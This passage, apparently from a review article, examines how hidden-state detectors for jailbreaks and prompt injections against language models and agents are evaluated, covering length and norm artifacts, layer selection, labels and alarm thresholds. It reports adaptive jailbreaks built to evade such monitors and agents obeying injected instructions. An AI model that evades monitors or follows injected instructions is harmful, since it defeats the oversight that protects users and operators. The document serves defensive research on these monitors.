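The table gives the F1 as Mohammad and Bayazıt added features one after another. The last column is for WildJailbreak alone.

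| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-7B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cosine only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Mean and total rise added | 85.5 | 85.2 | 88.5 | 97.1 |
| Monotonicity added | 85.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 97.6 |
| Curvature added | 86.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 97.9 |
| Onset added | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 98.4 |

The final cosine alone came within 2 points of the full detector on average. Curvature added 0.2 or 0.3 points, less than the 0.5 that Mohammad and Bayazıt treat as statistically significant. They call the onset layer the most valuable addition and credit it with 1.3 points on WildJailbreak, but onset adds only 0.5 points in the table. The 1.3 points are the combined gain from monotonicity, curvature and onset, which is still worthwhile on a benchmark where the score was already above 97.

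The best single layer, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.8 to 1.3 points below the full detector. On Llama, taking the maximum over layers, which discards layer order, lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Norm is unlikely to explain the results, because normalizing the hidden states raised the F1 by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

### What random directions reveal

Mohammad and Bayazıt also replaced the learned harm directions with random ones.

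| Setup | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, last token | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Learned directions, first token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Learned directions, last token | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Learned directions improved the F1 by just over 9 points. How much the random directions achieved depends on what a detector without any information would score, and for F1 that depends on the class balance. If a share $\pi$ of the prompts is harmful, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so its F1 for the harmful class is

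$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A detector that flags every prompt gets an F1 for the harmful class of 67 out of 100 if half of the prompts are harmful, and 77 if 63% are. If that were the metric, a random direction could score 77 without distinguishing harmful prompts from safe ones. But Mohammad and Bayazıt describe their metric as macro-F1, which normally averages the F1 of the harmful and safe classes. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0 for the safe class, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 50. With balanced classes and equal error rates, a macro-F1 of 77 means that the detector is right on 77% of the prompts.

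Their slides don't give the class balances, and the usual macro-F1 can't apply to every benchmark. HarmBench, one of the eight, contains only harmful requests, so it has no safe class unless the researchers added one. Without a safe class, a detector that flagged everything would score 100.

The first-token result adds to the doubt because the first token's hidden state contains no information about the rest of the prompt. If the first token is a fixed start marker, this state is the same for every prompt. Either the first word is remarkably informative on these benchmarks, or the metric gives high scores to detectors with little information.

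If the random directions do separate the classes, this is less strange than it sounds. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the average harmful and safe hidden states, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class. Along a random direction, the typical squared gap, in units of the variance within a class, is

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the variance summed over all coordinates. A random direction therefore works when the two classes are far apart compared with their overall spread, and features from many layers can combine several weak separations. Harmfulness could cause such a broad gap, but so could topic, formatting or prompt length. What the random directions can't measure is a gradual approach to a learned harm direction, so that explanation applies at most to the last 9 points.

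Length alone could produce a score of this size. Suppose the classes are balanced, and 77% of harmful prompts but 23% of safe ones exceed some number of tokens. Flagging every prompt above that length would then give an F1 of 77 under either definition. Such a gap is plausible, since jailbreaks in Saghir's data had more than three times as many tokens as benign prompts. But the HERALD slides include neither prompt lengths nor a length-only baseline, so they don't show whether length explains the score.

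One test gives weak evidence against a simple length effect. When Mohammad and Bayazıt attached benign suffixes to prompts, F1 on Llama fell from 86.3 to 81.5 with the longest suffix. If they attached the suffixes to harmful prompts, a detector that scored longer prompts as more harmful should have caught more of them. But a suffix also changes the text just before the last token, which may have hidden a length effect.

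### Ranks instead of distances

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that uses ranks instead of distances. MTK stores the hidden states of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from a new prompt and records the average rank of the 10 nearest benign ones.

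The average rank is 5.5 if the 10 nearest neighbors are all benign, about 11 if benign and malicious prompts are randomly mixed, and 805.5 if all 800 malicious prompts are nearer than any benign one. An isolation forest then compares the ranks with those of benign prompts. It scores how easily a few random splits separate one example from the rest. MTK doesn't need jailbreaks for training.

On four models, MTK's average AUROC across ten jailbreak methods was between 0.923 and 0.953. It beat seven other detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack. On Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks made with GCG, a method that adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request. It flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words.

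Ranking neighbors by distance does remove some artifacts. If every hidden state at a layer is ten times as large as at the layer before, the distances between states grow tenfold but the order of the neighbors stays the same. Norm growth across layers therefore can't dominate the score, and the result doesn't depend on a model's overall scale.

The norm of a single prompt can still matter. Suppose all hidden states point in the same direction, and the benign references have a norm of 10 and the malicious ones a norm of 20. Under Euclidean distance, a harmless prompt with a norm of 18 is closer to every malicious reference than to any benign one, so it gets the worst possible rank. Cosine distance would avoid this, but with any distance measure, a prompt's nearest neighbors may still be those of similar length, topic or format. A long jailbreak might rank as unusual only because the benign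 references are short, and none of the seven competing detectors is a token counter, which would help check for this.

Two datasets also appear in both the reference set and the test. The malicious references include prompts from AdvBench, and all the test jailbreaks are built from AdvBench requests. The benign references include 200 prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test's harmless prompts with alarming words. The 2% false-alarm rate may therefore be partly due to this overlap. The overlap with AdvBench seems less important. When Zhang and colleagues took all the malicious references from SafeRLHF instead, the AUROC on Llama 2 ranged from 0.818 to 0.929, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for AdvBench alone.

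The best argument for using many layers comes from attacks designed to fool a particular detector. Zhang and colleagues optimized jailbreaks against several detectors with full knowledge of how each one worked. HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with a refusal direction at selected layers, caught only 4% of the attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. MTK caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. But attackers can't optimize ranks directly, so the attack on MTK used an approximation and may have been weaker.

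MTK's isolation forest treats the ranks at different layers as an unordered set of features, so MTK doesn't measure movement, despite its name. Applying the same shuffle to the layers of every prompt would not systematically change the result. Zhang and colleagues do describe a typical path, in which jailbreaks look malicious in the middle layers and drift toward benign prompts in the deeper ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe nearly the opposite, a steady rise toward harm. The two accounts may be compatible, since HERALD fits a new harm direction at every layer while MTK compares jailbreaks with plain requests. But the path a jailbreak appears to take evidently depends on the reference a researcher chooses.

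The controls in these five studies differ widely. A dash means that the comparison doesn't apply.

| Study | Series | Length | Norm | Single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yung and colleagues | Words | No length-only baseline in the main text | Part of the curvature formula | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Turns or growing prompts | Total path length removed | Angle ignores step size | – |
| Manson | Layers | Nearly equal by design | Not controlled | – |
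| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Layers | Suffix test only | Removed by normalization | 0.8 to 1.3 points lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Layers | No length-only baseline among the competing detectors | Scale of each layer removed | Only halves of the network compared |

Most of the gaps in this table are missing controls. There is much less evidence of an actual artifact. Global dimension tracked length in the CurvaLID study, and the formula for curvature makes the negative correlation that Manson found more likely.

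### Position against motion

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) directly compared the position of a trajectory with its motion, using seven benchmarks and nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, Sim and Park reduced the last token's hidden state to a margin, a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. They computed margins in three ways: from distances to the two class averages, from distances to the nearest labeled examples, and from a linear probe.

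For each kind of margin, they calculated 13 features. Seven describe position, such as the final margin, the lowest margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two measure motion toward the unsafe side, and four describe shape, such as path length and the first layer at which the margin crosses zero. They combined the features in a logistic regression. The table gives its AUROC with different sets of features, along with the AUROCs of three other detectors.

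| Detector | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks | Three hardest, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position features | 0.954 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Motion features | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| Shape features | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.690 |
| All features | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.792 |
| Linear-probe scores from all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.822 |
| Neural network on steps between layers | 0.945 | 0.897 | 0.821 |

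Adding motion and shape features to the position features raised the AUROC by at most 0.001. Of 23,481 individual predictions, the extra features corrected 108 and made 62 wrong. In the late layers, the linear probe's margins for safe and unsafe prompts differed by 2.18 standard deviations in position but only 0.10 in their change from one layer to the next. Sim and Park conclude that the signal comes mainly from prompts staying on one side of the boundary across many layers.

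Motion alone reaches an AUROC of 0.900, but these motion features add little once position is known, because motion and position overlap. A margin that starts near zero and ends at −5 must have moved at least 5 units toward the unsafe side. Similarly, the steps in a path add up to the difference between its last and first hidden states, so a neural network given only the steps can recover much of the position.

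Using several layers did help, especially when few false alarms were allowed. With 5% of safe prompts flagged, the best single-layer probe caught 68.6% of unsafe prompts and the full set of features caught 75.0%. The advantage was largest on WildJailbreak when it was left out of training. There, the single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.835 and the full set had 0.990. This supports the developers' claim that one layer can miss a jailbreak. But combining the linear probes' scores from all layers already gave 0.965 without any motion features.

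Sim and Park include no length-only or norm-only baseline. If unsafe prompts are longer, prompt length could keep a hidden state on the unsafe side of a boundary at every layer. Their comparison shows that position is more useful than motion for predicting these labels, but it doesn't show that position measures harm.

The tests on unseen benchmarks show that some of the position signal depends on the training data. The linear probe's standardized gap between safe and unsafe margins was only 31% as large on the three hardest benchmarks as on the training benchmarks. For distances to the class averages, the gap was 95% as large. A detector using only those distances had an AUROC of 0.837 on the three benchmarks, slightly better than the full set of 39 features. With 5% of safe prompts flagged, it caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 29.1% for the full set.

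## Sample size, layer choice, labels and alarm thresholds

Even on prompts matched for length and norm, the design of a test can make a detector look better than it is. Noise can look like a pattern in a small sample, and a search over many layers may pick one that scored well by chance. The labels may record something other than what the operator wants to detect. A detector with a high AUROC may still miss many attacks at the alarm threshold the operator sets.

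### Why hidden states are easy to separate

With $d$ = 4,096, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, which are its 4,096 weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Requiring the probe to score every unsafe prompt 1 and every safe prompt −1 gives one equation per prompt, $w \cdot h_i + b = y_i$, where $h_i$ is the prompt's hidden state and $y_i$ is its desired score. With 4,097 prompts there are as many equations as unknowns, so a solution exists for any choice of labels if the hidden states are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. Some probe would therefore separate the two classes perfectly even if a researcher labeled the prompts by tossing a coin.

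Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labelings remain separable as the number of points grows. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the result by adding one point at a time. Let $C(n, N)$ be the number of ways to label $n$ points in $N$ dimensions so that a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes. When a new point arrives, every separable labeling of the old points can be extended in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

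$$C(n+1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N-1), \qquad C(n, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

A probe's hyperplane need not pass through the origin. The constant $b$ acts as one extra dimension, so $N = d + 1$. For points on a flat sheet of paper, $N$ is 3. A straight line can separate all 8 labelings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labelings of four. For $d$ = 4,096, the formula gives these shares:

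| Prompts | Share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | about 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,500 | less than 0.1% |

Many safety probes train on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, well inside the range where any labeling works.

37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's argument treats all labelings as equally probable, which they never are in practice. This is a fair point about probes' performance on new data. Harmful requests resemble one another more than a random half of the prompts would, so a probe trained on real labels can succeed on new prompts where one trained on random labels fails. But both probes would separate their training prompts perfectly, so training accuracy can't distinguish them.

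Perfect separation of training data is also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets, including one on sarcasm and one on hate speech, at each of 28 layers. A linear classifier with a very weak penalty on large weights made no training errors in 152 of the 168 dataset-layer combinations. The labels were real, so some of the separation probably reflects differences between the classes.

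When classes are easy to separate, it can also be hard to choose between probes. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), training sets with 100 examples per class gave a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 at every penalty strength tried, so the choice depended on how the software broke ties. Taking the first maximum selected the strongest penalty, which made the learned probe a near copy of the difference between the class averages. This matters on harder data, such as a pooled comparison with 2,000 examples in which the difference of averages had an AUROC of 0.741 and a learned direction had 0.806.

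### Small samples and clean plots

Researchers often project hidden states onto one or two directions and plot the result. If they use the labels to choose the direction, the plot can show clearly separated classes even when the hidden states are pure noise. Suppose each of two classes has $n$ prompts whose hidden states are independent noise with a variance of 1 in each of $d$ coordinates. The class averages differ slightly by chance in every coordinate, and these differences add up to a distance of about $\sqrt{2d/n}$. With 100 prompts per class and $d$ = 4,096, the distance is about 9. Along the line between the averages, the prompts in each class have a standard deviation of only about 1, so the plot shows two tight clusters about nine standard deviations apart. New prompts projected onto the same line would show no gap.

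Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, doesn't use the labels and so avoids this problem. But a PCA plot of a small sample can still mislead. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2024) points out that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about what jailbreaks do to hidden states. They disagreed about whether the main effect was in the early layers or in the middle or late ones, and whether the shift from harmful to benign was gradual or abrupt. Their samples typically had about 100 prompts.

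Gao and colleagues repeated some of the earlier plots with more data. With 100 prompts of each type, harmful and benign prompts formed separate groups, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, about half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts. In another comparison, jailbreaks were close to benign prompts when the plot had 60 prompts of each type, but separate from both groups when it had 500. They then analyzed 32,507 prompts on Vicuna-7B and concluded that jailbreaks move hidden states out of the harmful region from the early layers onward.

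They write that the earlier contradictions "may stem" from small samples, and the changed plots support this. But the earlier studies also measured different things. For example, one examined the words that intermediate layers would predict, while another looked for a pattern specific to safety. A larger set of prompts may also be more varied, so size may not be the only thing that changed.

Gao and colleagues' plots are not enough to support their conclusion that harmful and benign prompts are not linearly separable in most layers. The plots are two-dimensional projections, and groups that overlap in two dimensions may be fully separate in 4,096. At their sample size, a random labeling would almost certainly not be linearly separable, so training a linear probe on the full hidden states would have been an informative test.

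### Picking the best layer

A researcher who trains a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best test score has given chance 32 opportunities. How much this matters depends on the size of the test. For a detector that has learned nothing, the AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_u + n_s + 1}{12\, n_u n_s}}$$

where $n_u$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of unsafe and safe test prompts. With 20 of each, $\sigma$ is about 0.09. The largest of 32 independent, normally distributed values lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would have an AUROC of about 0.69 without any signal.

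Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the last. The inflation is therefore smaller, but no general rule gives the size of the reduction. In one case in the table, 32 layers vary only as much as five independent ones would.

| Test prompts per class | Standard deviation | Best of 5 independent layers | Best of 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
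| 100 | 0.041 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

An AUROC of 0.69 can be strong evidence in a larger test. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a question lacks information needed to answer it. Its lowest headline AUROC was 0.686, almost exactly what the best of 32 layers would reach by chance in the 40-prompt test. But the 0.686 came from 423 examples and was about seven standard errors above 0.5, which is overwhelming evidence even after correcting for a search over 49 layers.

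Results are especially unreliable when one class has very few examples. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call tools, used probes to decide which layer to modify. For its Qwen model, the data for choosing the layer contained only two unsafe responses, both from the same family of scenarios. The researchers compared layers by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and other responses classified correctly. With only two unsafe responses, changing the prediction for one of them moves this measure by 25 points. Of the 10,000 random resamples drawn to estimate uncertainty, 3,491 contained only one class. The researchers warn that their intervals don't account for picking the best layer, but they kept the final test data out of that choice.

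Evidence on the size of the problem is mixed. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measured it in general machine learning, using simulated data with no signal. A significance test that didn't account for the search among candidate models gave a false positive 10% of the time with four candidates and 24% with eight. Repeating the search within the test lowered the rates to 3.3% and 4.0%.

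Studies of hidden states have found much less inflation. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) studied probes that detect a model's false statements. It used nested cross-validation, which chooses settings on one set of splits and tests them on another, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.010. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports differences of +0.005 and −0.026 for two models and concludes that tuning did not inflate its results. However, the search it describes was over the number of dimensions in the classifier, so the comparison provides little evidence about choosing a layer.

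Inflation is also limited when neighboring layers score alike. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), scores varied little across layers in three of the four model families, so the chosen layer was representative of those around it. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, detectors that project hidden states onto one direction fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, compared with 0.975 at the selected layer, 22. A detector based on angles stayed above 0.95 throughout, so the layers where the projections failed still contained the information.

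A fixed rule for choosing the layer avoids a search but can pick a poor layer. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses one layer in the middle-to-late part of each model. On LLaMA3-8B, the AUROC was 0.956 at that layer and between 0.785 and 0.924 at the others tested. On Gemma-4-26B, it was 0.828 at the layer chosen by the rule and 0.963 at layer 12. That gap of 0.135 is large, although the paper describes the rule as workable and the possible gain from a search as small. Testing one detector at a tuned layer and another at a default layer could easily reverse their ranking.

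Which layer works best can also be a clue to what a probe has learned. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the best layer for detecting biased text was often the first or second. The paper attributes this to vocabulary, since information about individual words is strongest in those layers. On an easier version of the task, AUROC was close to 1 at every layer. Near-perfect scores at every layer may therefore mean that the benchmark is too easy to show differences between layers.

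Choosing the layer without the test data removes the bias. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training set from 32 layers, taking the earliest in a tie. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searched 1,089 locations in a model for information about demographic identity, choosing locations with three prompt templates and scoring them on a fourth. A search this large needs some correction, because if the locations were independent, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.80 by chance in a test with 20 prompts per class. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) repeats its whole search of 29 layers on shuffled labels to measure how high the best layer scores by chance.

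The chance baseline must include the same search as the reported score, such as picking the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with random directions, whose AUROCs, averaged over ten runs with 100 test prompts per class, are near 0.5 at every layer. The average would be about 0.5 even if the two classes were far apart, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2 and both directions are equally likely. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative because it suggests that most random directions don't separate these classes. But neither the average nor the spread shows how high the best of many layers would score by chance.

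### Labels that answer a different question

An agent may read a prompt injection and ignore it, so a label that marks the presence of an attack differs from one that marks unsafe behavior. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, calls the first "exposure" and the second "commitment". This distinction helps explain why Gupta and Tembey's detectors scored so differently on successful and failed attacks.

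Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B on office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. Of 280 cases, 40 contained no attack. In another 99 the agent met an attack but acted safely, and in 141 its next tool call was unsafe, meaning that it used one of the tools the injection was trying to trigger. Sinha first trained a simple probe to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. The probe compares the last token's hidden state at one layer with the average of each class.

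The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 at distinguishing attacked but safe cases from clean ones, but only 0.629 at distinguishing attacked agents that acted unsafely from those that didn't. It raised an alarm before the unsafe action in all 141 unsafe cases, but it also raised one in all 99 cases where the agent had resisted the attack and in 18 of the 40 clean ones.

The overall AUROC hides this difference because it averages over two kinds of safe case. If the probe ranks every unsafe case above every clean one, then

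$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{99 \times 0.629 + 40 \times 1.000}{139} \approx 0.736$$

which matches the overall figure that Sinha reports. With 400 clean cases instead of 40, the same formula gives 0.93. The probe would be no better at predicting unsafe actions, but the benchmark would make it look much better.

Sinha then trained new probes on attacked cases only, using hidden states from before the action. A logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.853, so the hidden states contained information about what the agent would do, but the original training labels had not required the probe to use it. When Sinha split the data so that all cases with the same user task stayed together, the AUROC was 0.795.

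A classifier that used only the words visible to the agent did equally well, scoring 0.855, or 0.780 when tasks were kept together. The result therefore doesn't show that hidden states contain more information than the text. Hidden states did detect exposure better than text, where the best text classifier reached 0.908. Asking the model to predict its own compliance worked poorly, with an AUROC of 0.615.

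On other models, probes trained with the same labels learned different things. On OLMo-2-7B, the original type of probe detected both exposure (AUROC 0.957) and commitment (0.785). On Mistral-7B, it detected commitment (0.835) but scored only 0.282 on exposure, so it tended to rate clean cases as more dangerous than attacked but safe ones. This is probably because 313 of Mistral's 353 safe cases contained an attack, so the probe learned to treat attacks without compliance as safe. Training on attacked cases alone worked for both models, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.912.

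Predictions of unsafe actions were also fragile. When Sinha applied the logistic probe to four new attack templates, its AUROC fell to 0.572, while a probe based on class averages scored 0.756. Only 33 of the 160 cases in that test were unsafe, and all the experiments used one benchmark.

Exposure can still be the right target for a defense that removes injected text before the agent acts, because that defense needs to find every attack, including those the agent would have resisted. But Sinha's first probe would not suit an operator who wants to interrupt only agents about to do harm, because it would raise an alarm on every attacked case.

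### Errors in the evaluation code

Sound labels and a large sample don't help if the evaluation code is wrong. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (June 2026), Mitra compared several defenses based on hidden states and proposed a new probe. A note on the paper's first page, dated November 2026, states that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including the central finding and the results for the new probe.

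The rest of the paper is unchanged, so the abstract still presents the original scores as findings. Anyone who quotes the abstract or works from the first version could easily repeat a result that Mitra no longer supports. The note refers to a list of errors in the project's code repository but doesn't describe them, so readers can't tell from it whether the data, the labels or the scoring went wrong.

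Mitra tested seven models and reported confidence intervals, but neither protects against code that measures the wrong thing. A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary with another sample of prompts, and more prompts would only make the wrong result more precise. An error in shared code can affect every model in the same way.

The note exempts one theoretical argument, that a defense which checks only whether a hidden state looks benign at a single layer cannot catch an attack whose hidden state looks benign there. This is true almost by definition, but the paper's experiments can no longer help show how often real attacks achieve it.

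In Sinha's first runs, the prompts used to record hidden states included the agent's proposed tool call and information about the attack, which inflated the scores. Sinha found the leak through detailed records of each run and removed the extra information before producing the published results.

### From AUROC to an alarm threshold

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use because they flag too many safe inputs. If the scores of safe and unsafe inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, the share of unsafe inputs caught (TPR) at a given false-alarm rate (FPR) is

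$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. An AUROC of 0.957 then means catching 78% of unsafe inputs with 5% false alarms, 54% with 1% and 25% with 0.1%. Real scores can do better or worse, since two detectors with the same AUROC may differ greatly among the few highest-scoring safe inputs.

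In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026; not the Gao of the 2024 study) tested detectors at thresholds set in advance on separate safe examples, to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The tests covered high-stakes inputs, requests that a model would refuse, and agents that carried out an injected instruction. The first three rows of the table cover detectors that combine hidden states with information from the text.

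| Test | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Hijacked agents, last token | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Hijacked agents, mean pooling, hidden states only | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

On high-stakes inputs, the detector with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64.2% of the cases at the 5% setting, mainly because the threshold was too strict. Gao had only 69 safe examples to set it with, which led to an actual false-alarm rate of 0.66%. At that rate, the normal formula predicts that the detector would catch only 48%, so poor ranking was not the main reason for the misses.

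An operator needs enough safe examples to show that a threshold will rarely cause false alarms. If more than 5% of safe inputs would exceed a certain score, the chance that none of $m$ independent safe examples exceeds it is less than $0.95^m$, which drops below 5% at $m$ = 59. With 59 examples, an operator can therefore use the highest score among them as the threshold, but with fewer, no threshold meets the standard. A fourth test, on web agents, had only 23 independent safe examples, so Gao set no threshold for it, although the AUROC for hidden states was 0.874.

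The last row of the table combines a high AUROC with no detections. The AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts by the agent, while the alarm rates apply to whole cases with up to ten attempts each. A case causes a false alarm if any safe attempt in it scores above the threshold. As with maximum pooling, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts, from 5% for one attempt to 40% over ten independent attempts. To keep the rate for whole cases within the allowed limit, Gao had to set the threshold so high that the detector caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. An operator whose agents make one attempt per task would need a different threshold, so this result doesn't apply to every deployment.

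A threshold can also fail when the inputs change. A threshold meant to keep the last-token detector's false alarm rate within 10% gave a rate of 20% on the test cases. The version using hidden states alone had a similar rate, 18.7%. Gao calculates that a rate that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold.

Choosing a detector by AUROC can favor the worse alarm. In the refusal test, Gao retrained a detector to do well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this result as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection much worse.

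### When attacks are rare

As the earlier example of flagging every prompt above 300 tokens showed, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 64% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 64 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. About 1.3% of the alarms are real, so a reviewer would check about 79 alarms for each attack found. If one input in ten were an attack, about 59% of the alarms would be real.

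This example uses the full 5% budget. The 0.66% false-alarm rate that Gao measured on high-stakes inputs would produce about 660 false alarms, and 9% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.064%. Certifying a rate that low would take at least 4,700 independent safe examples, by the same reasoning that gives 59 for a 5% budget. This is far more than the 69 in Gao's test.

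A precision of 1.3% may be acceptable if an alarm sends the input to a slower, more accurate check, but an alarm that blocks the user would interrupt about 5% of ordinary requests.

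## Controls that separate a safety signal from an artifact

A high score can come from length, norm, dataset identity or a lucky choice of layer, and no single control rules out all of these. Researchers therefore need several controls, starting with those that take the least work. Each control can mislead by leaving part of an artifact in place or by removing part of a real signal.

### Simple baselines

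The first step is to run three classifiers that don't need the detector. A length-only baseline uses the number of tokens or turns, a norm-only baseline uses the norm of the hidden state that the detector reads, and a text-only baseline uses the words. All three should use the same training and test prompts as the detector. If the token count alone reaches an AUROC of 0.95 and the detector reaches 0.96, the benchmark offers almost no evidence that the detector recognizes harm.

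Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives a good example of a demanding text-only baseline. Kazei's probes predict how a small language model will respond to a factual question, using the last prompt token's hidden state before the answer begins. Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states:

- a logistic regression on the question's words and two-word phrases
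- one on simple features, such as the number of characters, words, digits and capitalized words, and any year the question mentions
- one that adds the subject area to these features
- one that also adds a human label for the type of question (well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training data ends)

The probe's result is its accuracy minus that of the best of the four. The table gives the accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B. The second column is the accuracy of always predicting the more common class.

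| Prediction | More common class | Best baseline | Probe | Probe minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question about events after the training data ends? | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Will the answer be correct? | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Will the answer be correct? (obscure questions only) | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Will the model refuse or answer wrongly? | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
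| Will the model refuse or answer wrongly? (recent events only) | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The first probe was 36 points more accurate than always guessing the more common class. However, nearly every question about recent events names a year, and the text alone gave almost the same accuracy as the probe. On obscure questions, the probe did worse than a classifier that used only simple features. The refusal probes beat the baselines by about four times the standard deviation between test folds, so the hidden state contained information about the coming refusal that these baselines could not find in the question.

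A text-only baseline can be too weak or too strong. Kazei notes that the hand-built features are probably a lower bound on what a text classifier could extract, so a better classifier might reduce the probe's lead. But the harm in a request is usually in its words, so a strong text classifier may match a probe that recognizes harm. A lead of zero would then mean that the hidden states add nothing beyond the text, but it wouldn't show that the probe relies on an artifact.

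Norm-only and length-only baselines can fail if they test only whether one class has larger values than the other. Just before the final normalization step, the hidden states in Kazei's Qwen model had an average norm of 1,636 for refused questions and 1,627 for wrongly answered ones, so a threshold on the norm would be close to useless. But the standard deviations were 89 and 184, so the norms for refusals were much more uniform. If both distributions are roughly normal, scoring each norm by its closeness to the typical value would give an AUROC of about 0.71. A baseline should therefore also test how far each value is from the typical one, in either direction.

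### Comparing prompts of equal length

If length separates the classes, the next step is to compare unsafe and safe prompts of similar length. Suppose 80% of unsafe prompts and 20% of safe prompts are long. A detector scores every long prompt above every short one, but its ranking is random among the long prompts and among the short ones. There are four kinds of unsafe-safe pair:

| Unsafe prompt | Safe prompt | Share of pairs | How often the unsafe prompt scores higher |
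|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 64% | Always |
| Long | Long | 16% | Half the time |
| Short | Short | 16% | Half the time |
| Short | Long | 4% | Never |

The raw AUROC is 0.64 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 0.80. Within each length group it is 0.50, because the detector's score depends only on length. A detector that responds to harm regardless of length might also rank the unsafe prompt higher in 80% of all pairs. Its raw AUROC and its AUROC within each group would then both be 0.80.

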